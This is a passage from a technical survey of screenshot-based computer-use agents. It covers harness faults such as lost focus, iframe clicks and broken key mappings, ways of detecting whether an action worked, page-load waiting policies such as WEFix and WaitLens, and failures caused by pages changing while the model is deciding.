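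### Text that goes to the wrong place

Keystrokes on a web page go to the element that has the keyboard focus, usually the last one clicked. If an agent's click lands just outside a search box, the text it types goes to another element or disappears. The next screenshot shows an empty box, and the model tends to type the same text again. Han found repeated input in 15 of 70 development tasks.

WebFovea's fix combines the click and the typing. The harness finds the editable field at the given position, focuses it, clears it, types the text and reads back the field's contents. It still sends real keystrokes, because many sites show suggestions only while someone types. It also converts dates to the format required by the browser's built-in date fields.

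A second fault made typing actions fail even when the text reached the page. The template's prompt included an instruction to end the text with a line break to submit a search, but the code never pressed Enter. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions (22%). With the query in the box and no results on the page, a model could easily conclude that the search had found nothing.

With both repairs, the agent solved 4 of 10 targeted tasks instead of 2 and used 12% fewer steps. Han had expected less repeated typing, but the count stayed at six. The combined action may therefore help in a way Han did not intend, or the gain may be chance, since it is only two tasks.

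Focus faults are more serious when a model plans several actions at once. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current documentation for Claude's screen control, Claude may return a click, text to type and a screenshot request together. The harness should run them in order and stop at the first failure. But a click that lands beside a text field normally raises no error, so the harness then types the text in the wrong place.

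### Clicks lost in embedded frames

An embedded frame, or iframe, displays one web page inside another, often a chart or document viewer. In the screenshot, a frame looks like any other part of the page, but some of WebFovea's clicks on frames had no effect. Han confirmed this with a script that used no model. Three ordinary clicks on a frame near the bottom of the window did nothing, but one click sent through the DOM worked.

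The harness now checks for a change after clicking in a frame. If neither the frame nor the page around it has changed, it sends a full sequence of mouse events through the DOM to the element inside the frame. This solved a task about Bolivia's score on a dashboard of fragile states, which had failed in every earlier run. The first two clicks on "Bolivia" had no effect, so the harness sent the DOM events and the dashboard updated.

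This repair could cause trouble in an agent that does more than look things up. If the first click worked but the harness failed to detect the change, the second click repeats the action, which could put two of an item in the user's basket.

Things other than frames can also intercept a click. UI-TARS-desktop, an agent built around the UI-TARS model, keeps a small transparent status window on the screen. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which the agent successfully typed a WhatsApp message and then clicked where the send button appeared. Its own status window received the click, and the message was never sent.

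### Testing the hands without the model

Builders can find many execution faults before running any task. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) made a small desktop program that records every click and keystroke it receives. They sent it known actions and compared what they had sent with what it recorded. Then they asked models to perform simple actions, such as clicking a colored square, to find faults in the code between each model and the screen.

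| Requested action | What happened | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| Type `<` | The program received `>` | Keyboard mapping |
| Type accented letters | The letters were missing | Keyboard mapping |
| Scroll down five clicks of the wheel | The screen scrolled up by 600 | Gemini harness |
| Press Page Down | The harness typed the key's name as text | Gemini harness |
| Click while holding Ctrl | The harness released Ctrl before clicking | Qwen3.5 harness |
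| Move the mouse, then scroll | Only the move took place | Qwen3.5 harness |

A widely used setup was supposed to support 94 kinds of keyboard and mouse input, but 11 of them failed. After repairs, all 94 passed in five repetitions each. Such failures are easy to mistake for a weakness in the model. For example, a model whose scroll commands all run backwards will seem unable to find anything further down a page.

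### Values that appear only on hover

Some charts and maps show a number only while the mouse rests on a bar or a region. A clear screenshot taken at any other time doesn't include the number, so the model may estimate it from the height of a bar or conclude that the site doesn't provide it.

The template's code could already move the mouse without clicking, but its prompt didn't list hovering as an action. After Han added it, the agent solved 4 of 5 tasks that required hovering, up from none. The same version also included the coordinate repair, and hovering in the wrong place would reveal nothing, so the improvement probably came from both changes.

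Han also added a search that scrolls to a given piece of text, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. One task that had failed after 40 steps without the search took 12 steps with it. The search returns no text, so the model still has to read the answer from the screenshot.

Another addition, a tool that looks up DOM text near a label to verify a value, was less useful. The agent used it in five of six test tasks, but it fixed none of them. The model tended to look up short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements. Some sites also use special fonts that display the right digits while the DOM contains unrelated characters, so DOM text isn't always more reliable than the text on screen.

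### Did the action work?

In Anthropic's computer-use interface, a harness can answer a click with a plain "OK", which means only that the harness sent the click. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step and judge the result.

Shao and colleagues found a similar assumption in the code of Skyvern, a browser agent. One of its functions performs an action on the page and immediately returns a result marked as completed, without checking the page again. The agent then starts the next step without confirming that the action worked.

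The two main ways for a harness to check whether an action had an effect are to compare the pixels of screenshots taken before and after it, or to compare records of the DOM. WebFovea uses DOM records. Before and after every action, it records the page's address, title, number of nodes, text length, scroll position and focused element. If all of these are the same, the model gets a note that nothing detectable changed, with the name of the element under the click and whether it is clickable.

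The two methods miss different things:

| What changes on the page | Pixel comparison | WebFovea's basic DOM record |
|---|---|---|
| A clock goes from 10:41 to 10:42 | Change | No change |
| A map drawn on a canvas zooms in | Change | No change |
| A tooltip gives way to another of equal length | Change | No change |
| New rows load below the visible area | No change | Change |
| The focus moves to a text field | A thin cursor, easily missed | Change |

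Han had to correct the DOM record twice. At first it covered only the main page, so when a click inside a frame worked, the harness reported no change and the model abandoned the action. The record now includes the frame. For hovers and clicks on charts, the harness also compares a fingerprint of the text, so a new tooltip counts as a change even if it is the same length as the old one. For ordinary clicks, it compares only the length, so it will report no change if a filter changes nothing but a result count from 24 to 31.

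Pixel comparison needs a way to ignore clocks, advertisements and other irrelevant movement. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, filter out such changes before judging whether an action succeeded. Ordinary code finds the changed pixels, merges nearby ones into regions, and draws numbered boxes around the regions on both screenshots. A vision-language model then describes each change and discards the irrelevant ones. It is given the click's location but not its purpose, which should make it less likely to report the intended result when it didn't happen. In a second step, the model is given the purpose and judges whether the action succeeded.

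The researchers designed this two-step check after studying 223 failed runs of a more conventional agent, which showed a model both screenshots and asked whether the action had worked. Wrong answers caused 61 of the failures, and in 43 of those the model had misidentified what had changed. Across four models, the two-step check raised task success by an average of 5.94 percentage points on a Linux benchmark and 4.95 on a Windows one, but tasks took about 13% to 16% longer. The best of the four models completed only about 60% of the Linux tasks, far below the leading models of late 2026, so the check may help those models less.

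Checking after every action also takes time. When Aggarwal and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra take a screenshot after each action instead of letting it group several together, the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. Its score on the 50 tasks stayed at 91.6%. A strong model should probably check after important actions, such as submitting a form, rather than after every keystroke.

### When the model knows and carries on anyway

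Han added the "no change" notes to ten tasks in which WebFovea was stuck in a loop. The feedback was accurate, but the agent still solved 0 of 10 and used the same 400 steps in total. The model acknowledged the notes in its written thoughts, then repeated the action.

Han therefore put limits into the harness. For example, the agent can reload a page only twice per task, and the harness rejects a third attempt and explains why. Han removed a cruder rule, which stopped any task after six steps without a change, because it saved no failing tasks and ended one that would otherwise have succeeded. The same kind of signal, a lack of change, was more useful in the Bolivia task, where the harness responded by trying a different kind of click instead of leaving the decision to the model.

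Many other agents have no protection against such loops. Of the 40 agents that Shao and colleagues studied, 65% lacked progress checks, the most common defect they found.

An agent can also stop too early because the page shows a success message when nothing has been saved. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of seven kinds of consumer website. It ran each of 519 tasks once normally and once with a deliberate fault, such as an ignored click or a forged success response, and scored the runs using the data on the server. In one run, an agent submitted a product return, received the forged response, and declared the task finished without opening the order to check its status.

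Six agents that read the page as text failed 70% of the runs in which the site falsely reported success. They had also failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites, so the false reports explain only part of these failures. Across all the faults, 54% to 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed. For three agents that used only screenshots, the range was 65% to 94%. Real websites break far less often than these copies did, and the models date from early 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday failure rates. But they show that a "Saved" message is weak evidence that an action worked. A better check is to open the page where the result should appear, such as the order history, and a screenshot agent can do this as well as any other.

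### From 31 to 57 points with the same model

WebFovea's official score rose by 26 points in five days:

| Date in 2026 | Score out of 100 | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| August 29 | 31 | Coordinate scaling, dropdown action, hovering, no jumps to typed addresses |
| August 31 | 41 | Text search, back button, better distribution of tasks among browsers |
| September 1 | 46 | Marker removal, text-field action, Enter key, DOM lookup |
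| September 2 | 57 | DOM clicks in frames, search inside frames, 80 steps per task, retries of failed model calls |

The first submission already included the coordinate repair, so the 26 points don't include the largest improvement Han measured. Han never submitted the original template, which solved none of ten tasks in a local test with the same model.

Some of the gain came from finishing more tasks before the contest's time limit, not from better clicking. The first submission finished only 79 tasks and the second finished 97, which Han estimates accounts for about 7 of the 10 points between them. Each submission also combined several changes, so we can't tell from the scores how much any single repair helped. Each score comes from one run on live websites. If we treat the runs as independent samples of 100 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points.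 The rise from 41 to 46 could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 31 to 57 is much too large for that.

Han acknowledges the other limits. All the results come from one model, and some repairs, such as the scaling and the marker removal, address peculiarities of that model and its service. Most tests of individual repairs used 1 to 24 tasks. They are good evidence that the faults existed and that the repairs could fix them, but weak evidence of how much the repairs would help another agent.

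The study by Shao and colleagues gives a better idea of how widespread such faults are. They confirmed 335 failures, and 90% of the 40 agents had more than one type of defect. In 86.6% of the failures the agent behaved incorrectly, including 119 cases in which it carried on without reporting an error. The total isn't a failure rate, because the team first confirmed 99 defects from users' reports, then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents and counted each one they could reproduce. Most of the projects were also less than a year old. Only 15% of the agents used a detector, OCR or a separate grounding module to find their targets, but the faults in reading replies, typing and checking results don't depend on that choice.

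The team also built a program that looks for missing checks in an agent's code. On 20 further agents, it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms. One false alarm was in Skyvern, where the program flagged a short pause after pressing Escape, although the surrounding code already handled a failure there. A tool like this can show a builder where to look, but someone still has to read the code.

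WebFovea's model works from screenshots, but many of the harness's repairs use the DOM to set dropdowns, find text fields, click inside frames, search for text and detect changes. These repairs would not work inside a remote desktop and would help little with a canvas application. The coordinate scaling, marker removal, Enter key and hovering would work in both. Without the DOM, a builder would have to use the keyboard for dropdowns, zoom in on a field to read back its text, and compare pixels to see whether a click had worked.

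## Deciding when a page has finished loading

After each action, the harness gives the page some time to respond and then takes a new screenshot. If it doesn't wait long enough, it takes a premature screenshot, which doesn't yet show what the last action did. The detector, the OCR and the language model then all work from the wrong picture. A screenshot can also be complete but go out of date before the agent clicks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) classifies this as a separate timing failure.

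### How a page arrives

Suppose an agent clicks "Search" on a flight site. The results page might arrive like this, with made-up times:

| Time after the click | What has arrived | What a screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Nothing | The old search form |
| 0.5 s | The HTML | A header above a white area |
| 1.0 s | The scripts | Filters and gray placeholder rows |
| 1.8 s | Data from one airline | Four flights, the cheapest at $310 |
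| 3.2 s | Data from the other airlines | Eleven flights, the cheapest at $240 |
| 4.0 s | Images and advertisements | Logos, and a banner that pushes the list down |

The HTML of such a page often contains no flights. The page's scripts request them from a server and add them to the DOM when they arrive. Many sites also load the rest of a list only when the user scrolls near the end of what is shown, so an agent that stays at the top of the page might never see the twelfth flight.

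The browser fires a "load" event when the files that the HTML itself refers to have arrived. The event doesn't wait for data that scripts request afterwards, so here it might fire at 1.0 seconds, when the list is all placeholders. OXPath, a language for extracting data from websites, lets the user set how many extra seconds to wait after the load event, and one example waits 60 (*Introduction to OXPath*, 2018). On single-page applications, where a script replaces part of the current page instead of opening a new one, a click may not trigger a load event.

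A screenshot doesn't show what content is still loading. On a flight search page, the area under the header may be white at 0.5 seconds because the flights haven't arrived. A badly designed site might show an identical white area when a search finds nothing, and even a perfect detector couldn't distinguish the two cases from one screenshot. The agent needs either a later screenshot or information from the browser.

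### Spinners, placeholders and half-filled lists

A parser like OmniParser has no category for "not finished yet". It would probably return something like this for the flight page:

| On the screen | Detector | OCR | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old search form | The usual fields and buttons | The usual labels | Clicking "Search" again |
| A spinner | One icon, or nothing | Nothing | Reporting that there are no flights |
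| Gray placeholder rows | Several boxes without text | Nothing | Clicking a placeholder as if it were a button or field |
| Four of eleven flights | Four correct rows | Four correct prices | Choosing the $310 flight |

If the old form is still on screen after a click, the model can't distinguish a slow page from a missed click. Clicking again is harmless if the button is "Search", but might charge the user twice if it is "Pay".

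A spinner is the easiest case, provided the captioning model can tell it from a three-dot menu, which OmniParser's failed to do.

The half-filled list is the hardest to catch because every box and price the parser returns is correct. The confidence scores are also high, since they cover only the elements that are present. The problem is worse on sites that display "0 results" until the data arrives, because OCR reads that text correctly too.

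### Waiting for a fixed time or a quiet network

The simplest policy is to wait a fixed number of seconds after every action. It needs no access to the page, but a delay long enough for the slowest page wastes time on all the others.

A harness that controls the browser can watch the network instead. *WEBSERV* (2025), an environment for training web agents, delays the next observation until no network request has been pending for a set period, such as 500 milliseconds. This also works on single-page applications, because it doesn't depend on a load event. If requests never stop for that long, the agent gets an error after a time limit, which is better than receiving a possibly unfinished page without warning.

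Advertisements, visitor tracking and chat windows can keep sending requests while the page is open, so the harness may reach the time limit on a page that was ready long before. The harness can also stop waiting too early. If a script waits 600 milliseconds after the last keystroke before sending a search, the network is quiet long enough for the harness to stop waiting before the search begins. The browser may also need time to draw data that has already arrived. *WEBSERV* overstates its method by describing it as a guarantee that dynamically loaded content is fully rendered.

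### What web testers learned about waits

Software testers had this problem long before web agents existed. An automated test might type a name, press Enter and check the age that appears. If the check runs before the server replies, the test fails even though the website works. Testers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

*WEFix* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the DOM was still changing when a testing tool moved on to its next command. In the tests of seven open-source web projects, this happened after 1,145 of 1,743 commands (65.7%), and the last change came 561 milliseconds late on average. A harness that takes its screenshot as soon as the browser accepts a click could likewise capture the page before it has finished changing, although many of these changes wouldn't affect what an agent needs to see.

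Their tool, WEFix, runs each test once and records the DOM changes that follow every command. It then adds a wait until the three properties that changed last reach their final state. In the example above, the new test waits until the age field contains "23".

To try it, the researchers took out the waits that developers had added by hand and found 122 tests that became flaky. They counted a test as fixed if it then passed ten times in a row:

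| Wait after each command | Flaky tests fixed, of 122 | Average run time compared with no added waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 89 | 1.27 times |
| 0.5 s | 106 | 1.68 times |
| 1 s | 118 | 2.35 times |
| 2 s | 122 | 3.7 times |
| WEFix | 120 | 1.25 times |

WEFix took about as long as a constant wait of 0.2 seconds but fixed 31 more tests. In the two tests it didn't fix, third-party software changed its internal state without changing the DOM.

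In *Towards a Robust Waiting Strategy for Web GUI Testing*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024) also used the DOM changes expected between consecutive actions to decide when a test should continue. On an industrial web application, this made tests more robust than conventional waits did and added little to the running time.

An agent can't copy these methods directly. A test repeats the same steps with known results, so the tool can learn in advance that "23" will appear. An agent opening a page for the first time has no such record, and the value it would need to wait for may be the answer it is looking for.

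WEFix's method of recording changes is easier to reuse. It starts by listening for one second. Whenever the DOM changes, it extends the listening period to twice the time that has passed, up to 20 seconds. If the DOM changes at 0.8 seconds, WEFix listens until 1.6. If it changes again at 1.5, WEFix listens until 3.0 and stops then if there are no more changes. Slow pages therefore get more time without per-site settings.

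With this rule, an advertisement that changes several times a second would extend the wait to the full 20 seconds. Liu and colleagues therefore filter out changes that recur without any command, such as rotating pictures, and changes that users can't see. They do this after the recording, when they have the page's complete history. An agent has to decide during the wait, so it will sometimes mistake an advertisement for loading content, or loading content for an advertisement.

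Nor does watching the DOM help with a canvas or a remote desktop.

### Waiting for the picture to stop changing

An agent that has only pixels can take a screenshot every quarter of a second and continue when two in a row match. This works in any program, but advertisements, videos and even a blinking text cursor can prevent a match. The harness can ignore areas that keep moving, but it may then also ignore a loading spinner and continue before the page is ready.

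The screen can also stay still while a page is loading. On the flight page, nothing changes for the first half second, so screenshots at 0.1 and 0.35 seconds would match and the agent would receive the old form. The harness can avoid this by waiting for the screen to change and then stop changing. But an action with no visible effect will then use up the whole time limit, and the harness would still treat the placeholder rows, which stay the same for 0.8 seconds, as a finished page.

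Some agents let the model choose what to wait for. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a tool that pauses until a given text appears or disappears, so the model can wait for a success message or for a loading indicator to go. A screenshot agent could do the same by running OCR repeatedly. The wait ends too early if the chosen text is already on the old page, as "Flights" may be. Waiting for "Searching..." to disappear also ends too early if the word hasn't appeared yet.

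Harnesses can also combine methods, as Han's WebFovea does by adjusting the wait to each page and letting the model reload it.

### Sixty-three percent of the waiting was wasted

The best data on waiting in screenshot agents come from Meituan, a Chinese company whose apps sell local services such as food delivery and hotel rooms. Meituan tests its apps with agents that read the screen, and these agents waited 20 seconds after every action. *WaitLens* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recordings of such tests, made on four low-end phones with slow connections. For each of 468 clicks, two people marked when the screen became ready, and a third settled disagreements. A screen counted as ready once the main response to the click had appeared with enough information for the agent's next step, even if an advertisement had yet to load.

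The median screen was ready after 6.97 seconds, and all but five were ready within 20. On average, the agent kept waiting for 12.58 seconds after the screen was ready, which was 62.9% of its fixed 20-second wait. Over all the clicks, this extra waiting took up about 98 of the 156 minutes the agent spent waiting.

Calls to the language model took 54.8% of the time between actions, and waiting took 42.3%. A policy that always stopped waiting as soon as the page was ready would have cut the total time between actions by about 27% (0.423 × 0.629).

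### A model trained to recognize a finished screen

AdaT, an earlier system for mobile testing, uses a small image classifier to decide from a single screenshot whether a screen is fully or partly rendered. Ikeura and colleagues show that one screenshot is not always enough. In a recording of a music app, a playlist's heading appeared after 1.25 seconds and its songs after 1.50 seconds. A screenshot taken between those times could be mistaken for an empty playlist.

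WaitLens is a vision-language model with two billion parameters that judges whether a page has finished loading. Every quarter of a second, it receives the screenshot from before the agent's action, a strip of up to four recent screenshots, and the current screenshot, and it outputs "ready" or "not ready". Two "ready" outputs in a row end the wait. If that hasn't happened after 20 seconds, the agent gets the latest screenshot anyway.

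Soon after an action, the strip of earlier screenshots is short and the page is usually not ready. The model could therefore learn from the training data to answer "not ready" whenever the strip was short, without looking at the page. To prevent this, the researchers made extra examples of finished pages with short strips and unfinished pages with long ones. This lowered the share of unfinished pages that the model called ready from 29.5% to 24.6%.

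They tested several models on 848 moments from recordings of three tasks that WaitLens hadn't trained on:

| Model | Right answers | Unfinished screens called ready | Median time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaitLens | 86.1% | 24.6% | 0.24 s |
| The same model before training | 54.1% | 75.4% | 0.15 s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.6% | 74.9% | 1.61 s |
| AdaT | 49.2% | 100% | 0.03 s |

AdaT classified every screen as ready. Ikeura and colleagues used the published version without retraining it, while WaitLens had been trained on Meituan's own recordings, so AdaT may do better on the apps it was trained for. Developers who later used AdaT's approach on WeChat, another Chinese app, also had to collect new training data.

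The result for Qwen3.8-Max, a large general model, matters more to someone building an agent. It received the same series of images as WaitLens but accepted three quarters of the unfinished screens, so simply asking a strong model whether a page has loaded may not work well. However, it wasn't given information that an agent's own model would have, such as what the agent had just done or was looking for.

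### How long is long enough?

Ikeura and colleagues then compared complete waiting policies on 3,868 interactions recorded in Meituan's daily tests. They replayed the recordings and noted which screenshot each policy would have given the agent:

| Policy | Premature screenshots | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1 s | 71.8% | 1.0 s |
| Fixed 2 s | 23.6% | 2.0 s |
| Fixed 3 s | 13.2% | 3.0 s |
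| Fixed 5 s | 8.0% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed 10 s | 2.3% | 10.0 s |
| Fixed 20 s | 0.1% | 20.0 s |
| WaitLens | 15.6% | 2.2 s |
| AdaT | 90.8% | 1.9 s |

These screens became ready much faster than those in the first sample, after about 2 seconds on average. Nearly half became ready between one and two seconds after the action, which is why waiting two seconds instead of one helps so much.

WaitLens wasted an average of 0.9 seconds after a page was ready, compared with 18.0 seconds for the fixed 20-second wait. But a fixed 3-second wait gave slightly fewer premature screenshots than WaitLens and took only 0.8 seconds longer. WaitLens would offer little to someone who already has these recordings.

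With an adaptive policy, nobody has to know the right delay in advance. On the slow phones in the first sample, the median screen took nearly 7 seconds to load, so with a fixed wait of 3 or even 5 seconds, more than half of the screenshots would have been premature. An adaptive policy could wait longer for these screens, although Ikeura and colleagues didn't report how WaitLens performs on that sample.

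In one of the two typical patterns in WaitLens's premature screenshots, the page's layout was complete but its main content was missing. For example, a merchant's name was on the screen, but the list of offers and the purchase buttons were not. Without a spinner, the gap looked like an intentional blank area.

In the other pattern, the page looked complete and then changed. On one screen, a merchant's status, a booking link and the price of a voucher all changed after WaitLens had classified the page as ready. An agent that reads the price from a screenshot taken at that point will get it wrong, however good its OCR is. Ikeura and colleagues suggest giving the model the last action and the goal of the test as context for what the page should show. This should help more with missing offers than with a wrong price that looks plausible.

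These recordings all show mobile apps from one company, so the delays won't transfer to websites in general. The comparison also used replays, in which a premature screenshot couldn't change what the agent did next. Ikeura and colleagues didn't measure whether WaitLens changed how many tasks agents completed.

### The same delays over ten steps

Premature screenshots add up over a task just as missed elements do. If each screenshot is premature with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in ten steps is

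$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

The average number is 10*p*. For three of the policies above:

| Policy | At least one premature screenshot | Average number | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3 s | 76% | 1.3 | 30 s |
| Fixed 10 s | 20% | 0.2 | 100 s |
| WaitLens | 82% | 1.6 | 22 s |

The steps of a real task aren't independent, since a slow connection affects all of them. Premature screenshots would therefore be concentrated in fewer runs, with more in each, but the averages would stay the same.

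A premature screenshot doesn't always ruin a task, because the model may detect that the page is unfinished and wait again. If it did so a quarter of the time, about as often as Qwen3.8-Max did in the classification test, the 76% figure for the 3-second wait would fall to 65%. If it did so 80% of the time, the figure would fall to 23%, close to the figure for the 10-second wait.

Looking at the page again takes time, since calls to the language model took about 26 seconds per click in Meituan's first sample. At that speed, an agent that waited 3 seconds before each screenshot and detected 80% of its premature ones would need about one extra call in ten steps. Over ten steps, it would spend roughly 60 seconds on waiting and repeated steps, compared with 100 seconds for the fixed 10-second wait. A faster model would increase the short wait's advantage, provided it did detect the premature screenshots.

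It makes sense for an agent to wait longer when a mistake would be more serious. After opening a menu, it can take a screenshot quickly and take another if necessary. Before reading a final price or reporting that a search found nothing, it should wait longer and check that a second screenshot matches the first.

### Pages that never load

Some pages never become ready, so every waiting method needs a time limit. When the limit runs out, the harness should include a notice of the timeout in the model's input. Otherwise the model receives an ordinary-looking screenshot with no sign that the page may not be ready.

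Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built test pages with several such problems for *RealGUINoise*. One page takes a very long time to load, and another shows an error in place of the content. A third has a "Retry" button that always leads back to the same error, and a fourth shows a fake progress bar. They ran seven agents on normal and disturbed versions of their tasks, allowing three attempts at each task and ten steps per attempt.

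These four problems belong to a group of timing disturbances that reduced success more than any other group. The share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts fell by 35.3% relative to the normal versions, so an agent that normally completed 60% of the tasks would complete about 39%. Disturbances to a page's appearance reduced this share by 16.0%.

Wu and colleagues give no separate result for any of the loading problems. They group these problems with sudden redirects, phone calls and pop-up notifications on mobile phones. The calls and notifications reduced success by as much as 100%, so loading problems alone may have reduced it by less than the group's average.

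Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested loading faults separately. They placed a program between the agent and the website to delay or replace the site's responses. It simulated a network error by waiting 10 seconds and returning an error page, and a server error by returning HTTP status code 500. Reloading the page could fix either error, so they also tried telling the agent to refresh after a temporary error.

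| Tasks completed | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks on copied sites | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL, 112 tasks on copied sites | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager, 643 tasks on live sites | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Many agents gave up where a person would have reloaded the page. With a network error, the average WebArena run ended after about 3 steps, compared with 12.6 normally. The instruction recovered almost all of the loss on WebVoyager, some of it on WebArena, and none of it for network errors on REAL, where the drop from 4.5% to 3.6% amounts to a single task. The last figure in the WebVoyager row is doubtful, because the text of *WAREX* describes a gain of only 0.25%.

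The agents in these tests used GPT-4o and mostly read the page's code, so today's screenshot agents may recover more often. But the advice to reload is easy to include in a prompt, and an agent needs it whether it reads code or screenshots.

Kara and colleagues also delayed some of the pages' scripts, which left buttons visible but not working. Agents that controlled the browser through Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay passed 5 seconds, while those that used Selenium declined only beyond 30 seconds. A builder who switches between them should therefore retest the waits.

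A reload won't help with the "Retry" button in *RealGUINoise*, and with a limit of ten steps, each further attempt uses a tenth of the run. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents learn to distinguish a temporary delay from a permanent failure and detect when they have returned to the same state. The harness can handle most of this by allowing one reload, comparing the new screen with the old one, and alerting the model if the same error is back. The model can then try another route to the information or report that the page is unavailable, which is different from reporting "no results".

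Reloading is risky after a payment or any other action that changes something on the server. The order may have gone through even though the confirmation page failed to load, and a reload can submit the form again. The agent should open the order history before reloading.

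## Pages that change while the agent is deciding

A page can change while the language model is choosing an action, even if the harness waited for the page to finish loading before taking a screenshot. The agent then acts on a stale observation, a screenshot that no longer matches the page. A banner may have pushed a button down, a notice may have disappeared, a login code may have expired, or a new email may have moved every message in the inbox down a row. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped, because the screenshot matched the page when the harness took it.

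*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. The page shows its normal reading view, then an advertisement loads over part of it. An agent that chose its click from the first view can hit the advertisement and end up on another page. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found that this kind of failure was widespread, both in agents that read the page's structure and in those that use screenshots.

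Researchers have compared this problem to an old bug in operating systems, where a program checks a file and then opens whatever has that file's name a moment later. Similarly, a click at (920, 42) goes to whatever is there when the click arrives, even if the page has changed since the agent chose those coordinates.

### How far a target can move

The delay that matters is the time from the screenshot until the action takes effect. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents in games that keep running, calls this the action age. The action age is longer than the model's response time if the program doesn't apply the action immediately.

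If the target moves steadily, the click misses when

$$v \times A > d$$

where *v* is the target's speed, *A* is the action age, and *d* is the distance from the click point to the edge that is moving toward it. For a click at the center of a button 36 pixels tall that moves vertically, *d* is 18 pixels. With an action age of 5 seconds, the click misses if the button moves faster than 3.6 pixels per second. With an action age of a tenth of a second, the limit is 180.

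Most elements on ordinary web pages jump instead of drifting. A 60-pixel banner that appears above the button moves it by more than 18 pixels at once, so the click misses if the banner appears between the screenshot and the click. If the banner appears at a random moment in the ten seconds after the screenshot, an agent with an action age of 5 seconds has a 50% chance of missing, and one with an action age of 0.1 seconds has a 1% chance.

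### Four events and four failures

*One Step, Four Clocks* breaks this delay down using four events: the page changes, a new observation reaches the agent's controller, the controller commits to a decision, and the application receives the action. Their order determines which of four failures occurs:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Observing while the model is thinking |
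| Stale | A newer screenshot is available, but the agent acts on an older one | Checking the newest screenshot before committing |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives | Delivering the action faster |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Deciding faster |

Response time alone doesn't show why a click on a changing page failed. In two runs where the agent had to click a temporary notification, 400 milliseconds passed between the observation and the click's arrival, and both clicks failed. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so faster delivery could have made the click succeed. In the other, the notification disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a fresher screenshot.

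### When the deadline isn't the problem

The researchers built a set of test pages, ChronotopeGym, in which they control the timing of all four events. It has five tasks:

- In Disappearing Notification, the agent must click a button before it goes away.
- In Moving Balloon, it must click a balloon that drifts or jumps.
- In Expiring Authenticator Code, it must type a four-digit code that may change.
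- In Displaced Button, it must click "Continue" on a form while a banner pushes the button down.
- In Reversing Trading Signal, it must buy, sell or wait according to a signal that may reverse.

Each task runs under three conditions. In Paused, the task doesn't change while the agent decides what to do. In Live, the task keeps changing, and an action counts only if it is correct when the application receives it. Replay shows the agent the same changing screenshots as Live, but still accepts an action that was correct for the first screenshot. If an agent succeeds in Replay and fails in Live, it failed because its action was out of date, not because the changing screenshots confused it.

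The main experiments used 100 trials per setting. On Disappearing Notification, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4 seconds. On Moving Balloon, with the balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second, success also fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live. There the agent met the deadline but clicked where the balloon had been. Reversing Trading Signal gave the same result when the signal reversed after 2 seconds.

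To separate the effect of the screenshot's age from that of response speed, the researchers changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates and kept the model call and the click's arrival time the same. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed and clicks based on the latest one always hit.

### Keep, restart or update

An agent that detects a change while the model is thinking can carry on with the original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the action and correct only its details. The researchers compared all three with Qwen3.8-27B:

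| What changes | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button after 2 seconds | 0 | Not reported | 100 |
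| Named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The second row is the most surprising, because restarting turned every hit into a miss. The researchers attribute this to the time taken by the extra model call, which added up to 6.1 seconds. That can't be the whole explanation, since a restarted model also works from a newer screenshot. But if the first call took about 5.3 seconds, as in the notification task, the balloon would have moved about 11 pixels before the original click, compared with about 12 pixels in 6.1 seconds. If the balloon's edge was between those two distances from the click point, a slightly slower second call would be enough to make every click miss. The result at 2 pixels per second may therefore be specific to a narrow range of speeds.

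The result of 100 for restarting at 1 pixel per second is also weak evidence. A restart happened only after the balloon had moved 6 pixels, which takes 6 seconds at that speed, and the model had probably answered by then.

Querying the model again worked almost every time when the page changed once and then stayed still. Ordinary websites usually behave this way, so querying again is a reasonable fallback for a web agent if the delay is acceptable. It is a bad choice for anything that keeps moving.

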